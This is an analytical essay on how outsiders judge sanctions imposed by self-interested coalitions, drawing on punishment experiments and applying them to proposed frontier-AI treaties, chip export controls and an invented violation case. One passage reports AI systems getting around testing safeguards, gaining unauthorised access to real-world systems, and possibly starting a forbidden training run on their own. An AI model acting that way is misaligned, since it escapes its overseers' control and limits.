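A second survey, of 3,200 Americans in January 2022, added State Department replies to the accusations. In the election story, none of the replies helped, whether the department dismissed the accusation as a distraction, claimed that American interference had promoted democracy, or said that the United States had reviewed its policies. In the refugee story, dismissing the accusation did not help either, but citing America's wider record of taking in refugees reduced the loss of approval by 8 points, and admitting the fault and describing reforms reduced it by 11. Both of these last two replies also restored support for sanctions.

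Respondents also said whether they thought the American criticism reflected a genuine commitment, whether the United States was the best country to police such conduct, and whether it was morally equivalent to the accused country. Doubts about its commitment accounted for about 32% of the lost approval, doubts about its fitness to police others for 12%, and moral equivalence for 5%. These shares are rough, because the researchers could randomise the reminder but not the doubts. Still, they suggest that past misconduct hurts an accuser mainly because people infer a bad motive from it. Charging a coalition with rule-breaking can therefore persuade people that it is self-interested in other ways too.

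The surveys covered only the accuser's own public, and the accuser acted alone. Chow and Levin leave open whether publics in third countries react the same way. Many people outside the United States already know its record, so a reminder might change their minds less, but they may also already trust American motives less.

### Paying the punisher

Most experiments on profiting from punishment use small sums and players who never meet. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, Alam and Rai (2025) gave one player $20 to keep or split equally with a second player, who had no say. A third player could then remove $5 or $10 from the first player's money. Nobody received the money removed, but in some versions the experimenters paid the third player a bonus for removing it. The first player knew about the bonus but not its size.

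Among 950 Americans in the first player's role, about 58% split the money when there was no punisher, 59% when the punisher was unpaid, and only 49% when the punisher would earn a bonus. They chose before anyone had punished them, so they were reacting to what they expected of a paid punisher.

Players had some reason to worry about paid punishers. In a version with 12 rounds, unpaid punishers fined 51% of the players who kept everything and 8% of those who shared, while punishers who earned five cents per fine fined 72% and 23%. But the financial incentive to share was slightly stronger with a paid punisher, because sharing cut the risk of a fine by 49 percentage points, compared with 43 with an unpaid one. If players had cared only about money, they should have shared at least as often when the punisher was paid, but they shared less.

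Fair punishment didn't fully offset the effect of the punisher's bonus. Alam and Rai ran eight rounds in which a program fined every player who kept the money and nobody who shared. Sharing increased both with and without the bonus, but the gap between the two never closed. Changing the rules so that punishers could fine only players who had kept everything worked much better, and the bonus then made almost no difference to how many people shared. Sanctions might benefit from a similar limit, under which a coalition could penalise only a state that an independent body had found in breach. Even a coalition that stood to gain would then be less able to punish an innocent state.

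People don't seem to expect these effects. Alam and Rai let 399 people in the second player's role choose their punisher and told them to earn as much as they could. The most popular choice was a paid punisher, and most of those who chose one also wanted the heavier fine. With that combination, they could expect to earn $4.73, compared with $5.84 with no punisher. In a separate survey, people who imagined being the second player also trusted a paid punisher slightly more than did people who imagined being the possible target. A coalition's own public may likewise underestimate how much a profitable penalty worries everyone else.

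Other experiments support the same conclusion. *Profit-seeking punishment corrupts norm obedience* (Xiao, 2013) found that when people know an enforcer can profit from punishing, they stop treating the punishment as a sign that someone broke a norm. *Punishment*, a research review, describes an experiment in Liberia in which punishment by leaders increased cooperation only if the leaders received a flat fee for the job. The evidence on how profit affects punishers is less consistent. Neuroscience News' *People Hurt Other People to Signal Their Own Goodness* describes earlier experiments by Rai in which a bonus cut people's willingness to punish nearly in half, perhaps because they feared condemnation. In the 12-round game, however, a bonus made people punish more.

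### Punishing for oneself or for somebody else

In these games the bonus came from the experimenters. A coalition is more likely to gain from a change in the target's behaviour. *Norm-Signalling Punishment* (Nosenzo, Xiao and Xue, 2022) uses a game closer to that situation, with three players, A, B and C. B chooses between a communal project, which pays all three players £8, and an exclusive one, which pays B and one other player £12 each and the excluded player £6. Before B chooses, A decides whether the two players who benefit from the exclusive project would each have to pay a £2 fee.

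In one version, the exclusive project leaves out A, so A gains if the fee persuades B to choose the communal project. In the other version, it leaves out C, so A can only be protecting C. B has the same choices and payoffs in both versions. The fee is also too small to change which project pays B more, because the exclusive project still pays B £10 after the fee.

When A was protecting C, the fee raised the share of B players who chose the communal project from 38.5% to 55.4%. When A stood to gain, the share hardly changed, from 47.2% to 47.9%. People who had not yet learned their own role also rated how appropriate each choice was. They saw the selfish choice as less shameful under a self-serving fee than under no fee, but not under a fee that protected C.

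The fee backfired with some B players, who chose the communal project without it and the exclusive one with it. They made up 13.4% of B players when A stood to gain and 4.1% when A did not. These are only about 19 and 6 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain. A's motive was also not the only difference between the two versions. If B chooses the exclusive project, an A who protects C also has to pay the fee, while an A who acts for personal gain pays nothing. B may therefore have been responding to A's willingness to pay as much as to A's concern for C.

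The law of countermeasures favours injured states, but in this game the injured player's penalty carries a weaker moral message than an uninjured player's. Uninjured members of a coalition may therefore have the most persuasive moral case even though their legal case is the weakest, provided outsiders believe they have nothing to gain.

### Punishers whom the group chose

Baldassarri and Grossman (2011), in *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*, studied whether it matters how a punisher is chosen. They worked with Ugandan farmers who already belonged to the same cooperatives. According to F1000's *Legitimate authority?* (2011), 1,543 farmers from 50 cooperatives played a public goods game. In this kind of game, each player receives tokens worth money and decides how many to put into a common pot. The organisers usually double the pot and share it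 among everyone, and players keep whatever they held back.

In a group of ten, each token put in the pot becomes two, which are split equally, so every player gets a fifth of a token. A player who gives one token therefore loses four-fifths of it, but if everyone gives everything, everyone doubles their money. Each player does best by giving nothing while the others give.

In some groups, a monitor who was either elected or chosen by lottery could penalise players who gave too little. The farmers responded more to an elected monitor than to one chosen by lottery. In a companion article, *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation*, Grossman and Baldassarri also found that a central authority within the community increased cooperation. In *Building the Leviathan*, Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016) found a related result without an election. Groups failed to stop free-riding when every member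 punished separately, but they sustained cooperation when members could voluntarily hand their power to punish to someone else.

The vote to suspend Syria's rights under the Chemical Weapons Convention resembles these games fairly closely, because every member, including Syria, had accepted the procedure in advance. Ad hoc coalitions are different because their members choose themselves. But the comparison also makes treaty bodies look more legitimate than they are, because the farmers knew the monitor they voted for, nobody in the village could veto the result, and the losing side had no powerful allies.

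### Whether punishing earns trust

A coalition that gives up something to punish a violator might earn the trust of outsiders who suspect it of seeking profit. Jillian Jordan and colleagues tested this idea in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (2016). One player saw somebody refuse to share money with a stranger and could pay to have that person fined. A new player, who knew what the first had done, then played a trust game with the first player. The new player chose how much money to send, the experimenters tripled it, and the first player decided how much to return. Punishers were sent more money than non-punishers, and they returned more. Both effects weakened when the first player could also have helped the victim.

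Later experiments found the same preference for help. In *Why we don't always punish*, when choosing a partner, participants favoured a third party who had compensated the victim 82% of the time. They still preferred partners who had punished on another's behalf to those who had punished on their own. They preferred people who accepted an unfair offer on another person's behalf 45% of the time, compared with 73% for victims who accepted one themselves. So staying out of somebody else's quarrel can also reduce trust. *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* reports that people spend more on both help and punishment when a possible partner is watching, but the increase is larger for help.

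Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, found that helpers seemed more trustworthy when they acted without checking what it would cost them, but punishers did not. A government that boasts of imposing sanctions regardless of the cost may therefore gain less credit than it expects. *Third-Party Punishment or Compensation?* also found that people thought punishers less nice, and cites earlier work in which a punisher's good reputation did not necessarily bring practical benefits.

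Nichola Raihani and Redouan Bshary tried to explain such mixed results in *The reputation of punishers* (2015). They predicted that a reputation for punishing helps most when people have to deal with each other and punishment is the only way to show good intentions, and less when people can choose their partners and see directly who cooperates. Small states can rarely avoid dealing with large ones, which makes a willingness to punish more valuable. But they can also watch whether a large state keeps its own agreements and helps the victims of a breach, and if Raihani and Bshary are right, they should find this conduct more informative than its sanctions.

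### When outsiders prefer to do nothing

Outsiders may also think a penalty is the wrong response, whoever imposes it. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, asked 22,863 people, mostly students, about scenarios involving small offences, such as using up a common resource, listening to music on headphones at a funeral, sleeping in a restaurant, singing in a library or reading a newspaper at the cinema. Participants rated four responses from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 5 (extremely appropriate). The averages were 2.67 for doing nothing, 2.61 for an angry remark, 2.40 for gossiping about the offender and 2.02 for avoiding the offender in future.

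On average, people in 31 countries rated doing nothing as the most appropriate response, and people in the other 26 preferred an angry remark. In all 57 countries, people found sanctions more appropriate as the offence got worse, so these averages have little relevance to sarin attacks. They are more relevant to late declarations and missed deadlines, where many outsiders may see any penalty as an overreaction.

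Differences between countries suggest caution in inferring how states view sanctions from how individuals do. People in lower-income countries rated avoiding an offender, the response studied that most resembles an embargo, as more appropriate than people in richer countries did. Gossip, which is closer to publishing a report on the offender, was more acceptable in richer countries. Yet the governments of developing countries lead the opposition to embargoes at the General Assembly, although these attitudes would predict that they'd be fairly accepting of them. This may be because governments make foreign policy and the participants were students, or because poorer states expect to be the targets.

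### How far the findings apply to states

The results on motives probably carry over best to coalition sanctions, because they are similar in experiments about people and about governments. Players distrust someone who is paid to punish, and Americans doubt their government's sincerity when they learn that it has done what it condemns. Both groups seem to consider why the punisher is acting as well as whether the target deserves punishment.

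The sizes of the effects probably don't carry over to coalition sanctions. A bonus for each fine makes the profit motive obvious, while sanctions usually hurt some of a coalition's firms and help others, as in the Toshiba case. Players in these games also meet as strangers, whereas governments have alliances and histories with one another. Most of the games measure how a possible target behaves, not whether a bystander accepts the punisher's right to act. Nosenzo and colleagues collected ratings that come closer to a bystander's view, but the raters were British residents judging a £2 fee.

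Experiments have barely tested how selective enforcement affects people's judgments, though it is probably the most common complaint in the historical cases. In Chow and Levin's study, foreign governments accused America of double standards because of its own conduct, not because it was lenient towards another violator. Blauberger and colleagues' comparison of EU reporting procedures only hinted at unequal treatment. *Whataboutism in International Law* (2024) suggests why complaints about selective enforcement might matter more for coalitions than for single states. It ties the legal relevance of such complaints to duties of fairness, which generally arise when somebody exercises public power, and a coalition that claims to act for the whole world is claiming something like that power.

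### The missing experiment on coalitions

No published experiment appears to directly vary whether a coalition gains from its sanctions. Researchers could base such an experiment on the game with A, B and C, keeping everything the target faces constant and changing only who benefits.

People in uninvolved countries could read that inspectors have caught a country making a banned weapon, and that twelve states have stopped buying its steel. The target's loss and the cost to the reader's own country would be the same in every version. The coalition's gain would vary at random:

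- Its own steelmakers take over the lost sales.
- Its own manufacturers lose money because they have to pay more for steel.
- Its steelmakers take over the sales, but its governments pay the profits into a fund for the countries that the weapon threatened.

The versions with the fund would test whether giving up the profit restores trust, as the flat fee seemed to do in Liberia. The story would also vary in whether a coalition member had recently made the same weapon, and whether the coalition had not punished a friendly country for the same breach. Comparing the resulting twelve versions would show which form of the self-interest charge reduces trust the most.

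Respondents would first say whether the coalition has the right to impose the ban, and then whether their own government should buy the steel at a discount. The two answers would distinguish people who reject the coalition's right from those who accept it but want the cheap steel.

The researchers would need about 390 people for each version of the gain, or nearly 1,200 per country, to detect a drop in acceptance from 50% to 40% when a ban is profitable. Chow and Levin found a similar drop for sanctions. The researchers would test the other two charges on the same people, but they would need several times as many to find out whether the charges reinforce one another. A further group could read only the trade figures and each side's explanation of them, since outsiders seldom have a neutral source on why a coalition acted.

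## Proposed AI agreements: who would punish a violating developer or state

As of November 2026, no binding international agreement limited the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems) or set sanctions for exceeding a limit. The closest agreement, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law and provides no sanctions against members that break it. The EU can fine developers under its AI Act, but that is one bloc's law for companies that do business there. Governments called for stronger international controls in 2026, but they asked for standards, testing and verification and hardly mentioned penalties.

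### Two declarations without penalties

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which 22 political leaders endorsed. Hindustan Times (2026) reports that they asked companies for mandatory safety tests before release and asked UN members to explore a new international institution. The institution would set standards, make verification possible and convene governments when AI systems pass defined levels of capability. The call did not define those levels or propose a response to a country or company that passed one.

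The endorsers came from countries as different as Germany, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. On Thompson's account, outsiders would learn more from a verdict by such a mixed group than from one by the United States and its ten partners in monitoring the sanctions on North Korea. But neither the United States nor China, the two leading AI powers, signed. *22 nations, incluant plusieurs pays européens, soutiennent l'appel visant à maintenir l'IA* (2026) notes that Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea were also missing, and that Washington and Beijing had both rejected calls to slow AI development for safety reasons. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggests that Britain and France may have wanted to lead their own initiative. Britain prefers to work on standards through the G20, which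 it chairs in 2027.

France's own initiative, the Paris Call, followed on 9 November. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) gives the list of signatories published by the Canadian prime minister's office: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway; ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI; and four civil society groups. Global News also names Japan as a signatory, and its prime minister took part in the meeting. The American treasury secretary attended, but the United States is not on the list.

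According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the developers promised to disclose known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate their models and build in ways to shut them down. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is responsible for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. These promises are all voluntary, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French communiqué sets no timetable and no sanctions regime. A Canadian law professor told Global News that the promises would never work without regulators to follow them up. The declaration could still help later enforcement, because a coalition that wants to punish a breach needs common tests and incident reports to show that one occurred.

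### A draft treaty with enforcement built in

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, has a much more demanding plan. Its researchers think that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone if companies built it with present methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a fifteen-article treaty that would halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the will to adopt it.

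Nobody can reliably predict what an AI system will be able to do before training it, so the draft limits the computation used in training. It bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, and runs of more than 10²² need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would rule out new models trained with that much computation. Members would also have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in declared and monitored facilities.

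An Executive Council would govern the agreement. At first its only members would be the United States and China, though it could admit others. It decides by consensus, and either member can veto the decisions of the technical body that runs inspections. A complaint goes through these steps:

1. A member that suspects a breach notifies the accused state, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
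2. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the complainant can go to the Council, which can order an inspection. The accused state must then give access to the site within 24 hours.
3. If the Council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, make the state give up AI chips or call for sanctions.
4. Members can restrict trade, freeze assets, ban visas and appeal to the UN Security Council.

As a last resort, any member may use sabotage, seizure or military strikes to stop a prohibited project, and the Council reviews the action afterwards.

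The Council can only "call for" sanctions, so it seems a member could decline to join them. But the draft requires every member to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to stop dangerous development in countries outside the agreement. Selling chips to a country under sanctions would surely impede those efforts. Buying its oil might not, and the draft doesn't settle the question.

The procedure has a serious gap when the accused is the United States or China. The draft does not exclude Council members from decisions about their own conduct, so either country could block an inspection of its sites or a finding against it. African governments objected in 1998 that the states in dispute with Libya had voted on their own case. The same objection would be stronger here, because the United States and China are the countries most able to break the limit. The draft relies on the two countries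 to monitor each other through independent verification programmes, and both would receive everything the technical body learns. If one found the other cheating, it would probably have to impose penalties without a Council decision, and it would have a reasonable legal claim to do so as an injured state.

### States that never joined

Members would not sell AI chips or the equipment for making them to non-members, except with special permission. The restriction could extend to renting chips over the internet or using AI models remotely. A state that left the agreement would face the same restrictions. It would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

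In a companion post on countries that refuse to join, MIRI proposes incentives as well as penalties. Members would get access to shared computing facilities, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Non-members would face import bans on their AI services and then, if necessary, broader trade restrictions, economic sanctions and visa bans.

A state that never joined the agreement has not breached it, so members could not justify penalties against that state as countermeasures. They would have to defend the penalties as retorsion (unfriendly but lawful acts) or, where a trade agreement forbade them, under that agreement's national security exception.

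Scher and colleagues cite the UN sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test as a precedent for acting against states that leave a treaty. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions under the UN Charter, which still bound North Korea. A Council created by an AI treaty would have no such authority over a state outside the treaty unless the UN Security Council granted it.

MIRI also cites North Korea as an example of how the world can respond to a country that defies a shared rule. But North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, as Scher and colleagues concede, and by their reasoning a single such failure with superintelligence could be fatal.

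The better argument for their plan is that AI chips are much harder to replace than coal or oil. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them, and three Korean and American companies dominate the market for their memory. A third party that wanted to profit by supplying a violator would have little to sell, at least while these companies cooperated. Smuggling would still be a problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

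### Whether two powers may bind everyone else

The most obvious objection to the draft is that the United States and China would make rules for the whole world. Besides judging breaches, the two could amend the treaty for every member by agreeing with each other, while other members could only recommend changes. By contrast, governments that disliked the 2018 decision to let chemical weapons inspectors name culprits had been able to vote on it.

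Scher and colleagues reply that these two countries lead AI development, that no agreement could work without them, and that a small Council can react quickly when the technology changes. They expect other governments to join once those governments understand the danger. They leave the Council's final membership to negotiation, and recognise that other powerful states will join only if it suits their security and economic interests.

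That reply explains why the two countries need a large role in the agreement, but not why they alone should control amendments. Outsiders might still give weight to a joint American and Chinese finding. The two governments are rivals with separate intelligence services, so if both conclude that a country has a secret AI project, the conclusion is harder to dismiss than one from a group of allies. A joint finding would also give smaller states the reassurance that Voeten describes. But both governments would benefit from keeping competitors out of AI, so their consensus on that subject is much weaker evidence.

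The terms lend some support to the charge of self-interest. Countries could keep using models that companies had trained before the agreement, including those above the new limit, but nobody could train new models above it. Countries with the best models would therefore keep an advantage, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty left five states with nuclear weapons. MIRI also defends import bans on AI services, partly because foreign firms that ignored safety rules might otherwise undercut firms in the coalition. That concern is fair, but protectionists could make the same argument. However, the United States and China would lose the most from the halt, since their companies do most of the work it forbids. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its technological lead.

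Governments could also use the tracking of chips and researchers to control their own people. Scher and colleagues answer that an unrestricted race carries a greater risk of this, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. They suggest narrow powers and transparency as safeguards. The comparison supports their proposal only if the alternative is an unrestricted race, but governments could choose a milder agreement.

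### Certifying countries instead

In 2023 Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues proposed a milder plan in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. An International AI Organization would check whether each country regulates its AI developers to an agreed standard, and certify those that do. Each country would license and police its own companies. Members would penalize uncertified countries through their own laws, by banning imports of goods whose supply chain included AI from those countries. They could also refuse to export AI chips there.

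The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, already does something similar. It has about 40 members, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, including non-members, and banks elsewhere then deal more cautiously with those countries.

Certification would probably be easier for outsiders to accept than the MIRI draft. The standard would exist before anyone broke it, the same test would apply to American allies and rivals, and a country would know how to end the penalty. Certification would also punish a country with poor regulation before a dangerous system appeared. But companies now use AI in so many products that a ban on goods made with it could come close to a full embargo, and it would harm exporters who had nothing to do with the developers. Import bans also protect domestic producers, so a government with an industry to protect would have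 a reason to find fault with another country's rules. Much would depend on whether the certifying body was independent of such governments.

### Whether the company acted alone

Under certification, outsiders don't need to know whether a government ordered a company to train a forbidden model, tolerated it or knew nothing about it. That question would cause trouble under most other agreements. Toshiba Machine deceived its own government, but an AI company might break a limit with its government's encouragement, and the government could then deny involvement.

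International law makes it hard to attribute a private group's acts to a state. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it did not hold the United States responsible for all their conduct because it lacked evidence that the country had effective control of the operations. Owning shares in a company is also not enough to make a state responsible for the company's acts. This matters because governments increasingly invest in AI. Canada, for example, announced an investment of $1.6 billion in the AI company Cohere shortly before both signed the Paris Call. Without more evidence, a violation by Cohere would not count as an act of Canada.

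A government can also become responsible for a private act by endorsing it afterwards. In 1979 militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, and Iran's leaders then endorsed the seizure and kept the hostages. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1980 that this had made the occupation an act of the state. So a government's response to news of a developer's violation may be better evidence of state responsibility than its earlier contacts with the developer, and the response is easier for outsiders to observe.

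The MIRI draft makes attribution less important by giving governments their own duties. They must not permit a forbidden training run, must find and declare all large groups of chips, and must report and halt any forbidden run they discover. A coalition would therefore only have to show that a government failed to look for the chips or to act on what it found, not that it ordered the run. A government that never knew about a run could argue that it did not "permit" it, but it would still have to explain why it had not found the chips.

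Another provision goes too far by treating any unauthorised development beyond the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. This stops a company from escaping punishment by claiming it meant no harm, but it also puts a careless start-up in the same category as a secret state programme. Outsiders who care about proportionate penalties would have reason to object.

Sometimes neither the company nor its government may have intended the breach. The September call refers to AI systems that got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. If such a system started a forbidden training run by itself, the run would still exceed the limit, but punishing the government would be hard to justify unless it had ignored earlier warnings.

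### An invented case

Suppose the MIRI draft is in force, and Orrin Labs, an invented company in a member state other than the United States or China, secretly gathers 1,000 H100s in a warehouse. Scher and colleagues estimate that this many chips could reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in 11.7 days. Orrin runs them for 35 days and trains a model with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the limit.

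Detection would be uncertain. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about those with 1,000. Orrin's chips draw about 700 kilowatts, too little to stand out among ordinary industrial sites. Sales records might show that the chips were missing. In this case, a technician reports the warehouse through the treaty's confidential channel, and another member files a complaint.

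The home state must now acknowledge the complaint, investigate, stop any run still in progress and report it. If it does so promptly, seizes the chips and prosecutes Orrin, other members have good reason to leave punishment to its courts. They could still refuse to buy Orrin's services. Penalties on Orrin's parent company would be hard to defend unless it knew about the warehouse, as the Toshiba case suggests. If the home state denies everything and refuses an inspection, the refusal is itself a breach, and outsiders can recognise it without knowing who ordered the training.

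The fairest response would depend on what investigators found:

| What investigators find | Who has broken the treaty's rules | Response that outsiders could most easily accept |
|---|---|---|
| Orrin hid the chips from competent regulators, who acted once they knew | Mainly Orrin | Prosecution at home, and loss of Orrin's access to chips and foreign customers |
| Regulators never checked sales records or ignored warnings | Orrin and, through neglect, the state | The same penalties on Orrin, with outside monitoring and help for the regulators |
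| Officials knew and kept inspectors out | Orrin and the state | A halt to chip sales to the whole country, then wider sanctions if it still refuses |
| Officials ordered or paid for the training | The state, using Orrin | Sanctions on the officials and agencies responsible, as well as on chip supplies |

The speed of training is a problem for any such procedure. With 10,000 chips, Orrin would reach the limit in 1.2 days, before the government had to acknowledge a complaint filed at the start of the run. The model would already exist, so penalties would mostly serve to deter the next violator.

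It would also be hard to decide when sanctions should end, because a trained model is a set of computer files and inspectors can't prove that nobody has kept a copy. If the coalition demanded such proof, the home state could never provide it, and the sanctions could lose support as those on Iraq did. A better condition would be something inspectors can check, such as the surrender of the chips and a period of open access to the country's data centres. The draft does not require the Council to set any such condition when it calls for sanctions.

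### Controls on chips for China

The United States already limits access to chips to slow China's AI development, but it is not enforcing an agreement. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Japan and the Netherlands added their own controls on equipment in 2023. American rules also cover some chips that foreign companies make with American technology, so they restrict firms in other countries much as secondary sanctions do.

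China had broken no shared limit on AI, so it cannot end the controls by returning to compliance. American officials said they wanted to keep the technology from the Chinese armed forces. Shortly before the controls began, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies. That is openly a goal of strategic advantage, though it may be a sensible one for a government that fears a rival's army. In December 2022, China challenged the controls at the World Trade Organization, where the United States relied on its right to protect its national security.

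Later decisions made the security argument less convincing. In August 2025 Nvidia and another American chipmaker, AMD, agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. That December President Trump said Nvidia could sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, if the government received 25%. A government that believes a chip is dangerous in a rival's hands has little reason to allow its sale for a share of the money. Outsiders could reasonably suspect that the chips were less dangerous than officials had claimed, or that the government had put revenue and market share ahead of the danger.

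Scher and colleagues cite the American export controls as an especially relevant precedent for denying chips to countries outside their proposed agreement. The controls show that a few governments can restrict the supply of chips. But they may also lead outsiders to see a future ban as a continuation of American policy, serving one side as CoCom's rules did in the Cold War. An agreement jointly led by China would have to be quite different from the current controls. Under the draft, members could normally sell AI chips to each other, so Washington would have to give up much of its present policy towards China, though it could still veto sales of chipmaking equipment.

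### What the public thinks

Surveys show broad support for international rules on AI but provide very little information about enforcing them. In *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Nicole Gillespie and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, and about three-quarters thought AI needed international laws. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation found in 2024 that large majorities of both Republicans and Democrats favoured an international agency to regulate large AI projects. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in October 2025 and found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop it.

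None of these results shows that people would support punishing a violator if they had to make sacrifices themselves. They give up nothing by supporting an agency, while sanctions could make electronics more expensive or take away a popular AI service. A broken promise might make people more willing to impose penalties, as Tingley and Tomz found for climate treaties. But most people don't know how much computing 10²⁴ operations is, so a coalition might struggle to explain why it was punishing a country for an oversized training run.

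A useful survey would describe a case like Orrin's to people in countries such as Brazil, India and Nigeria. It would vary whether the government had known about the training, whether the company faced trial at home, and whether the finding came from the United States and China alone or from a wider group of countries.
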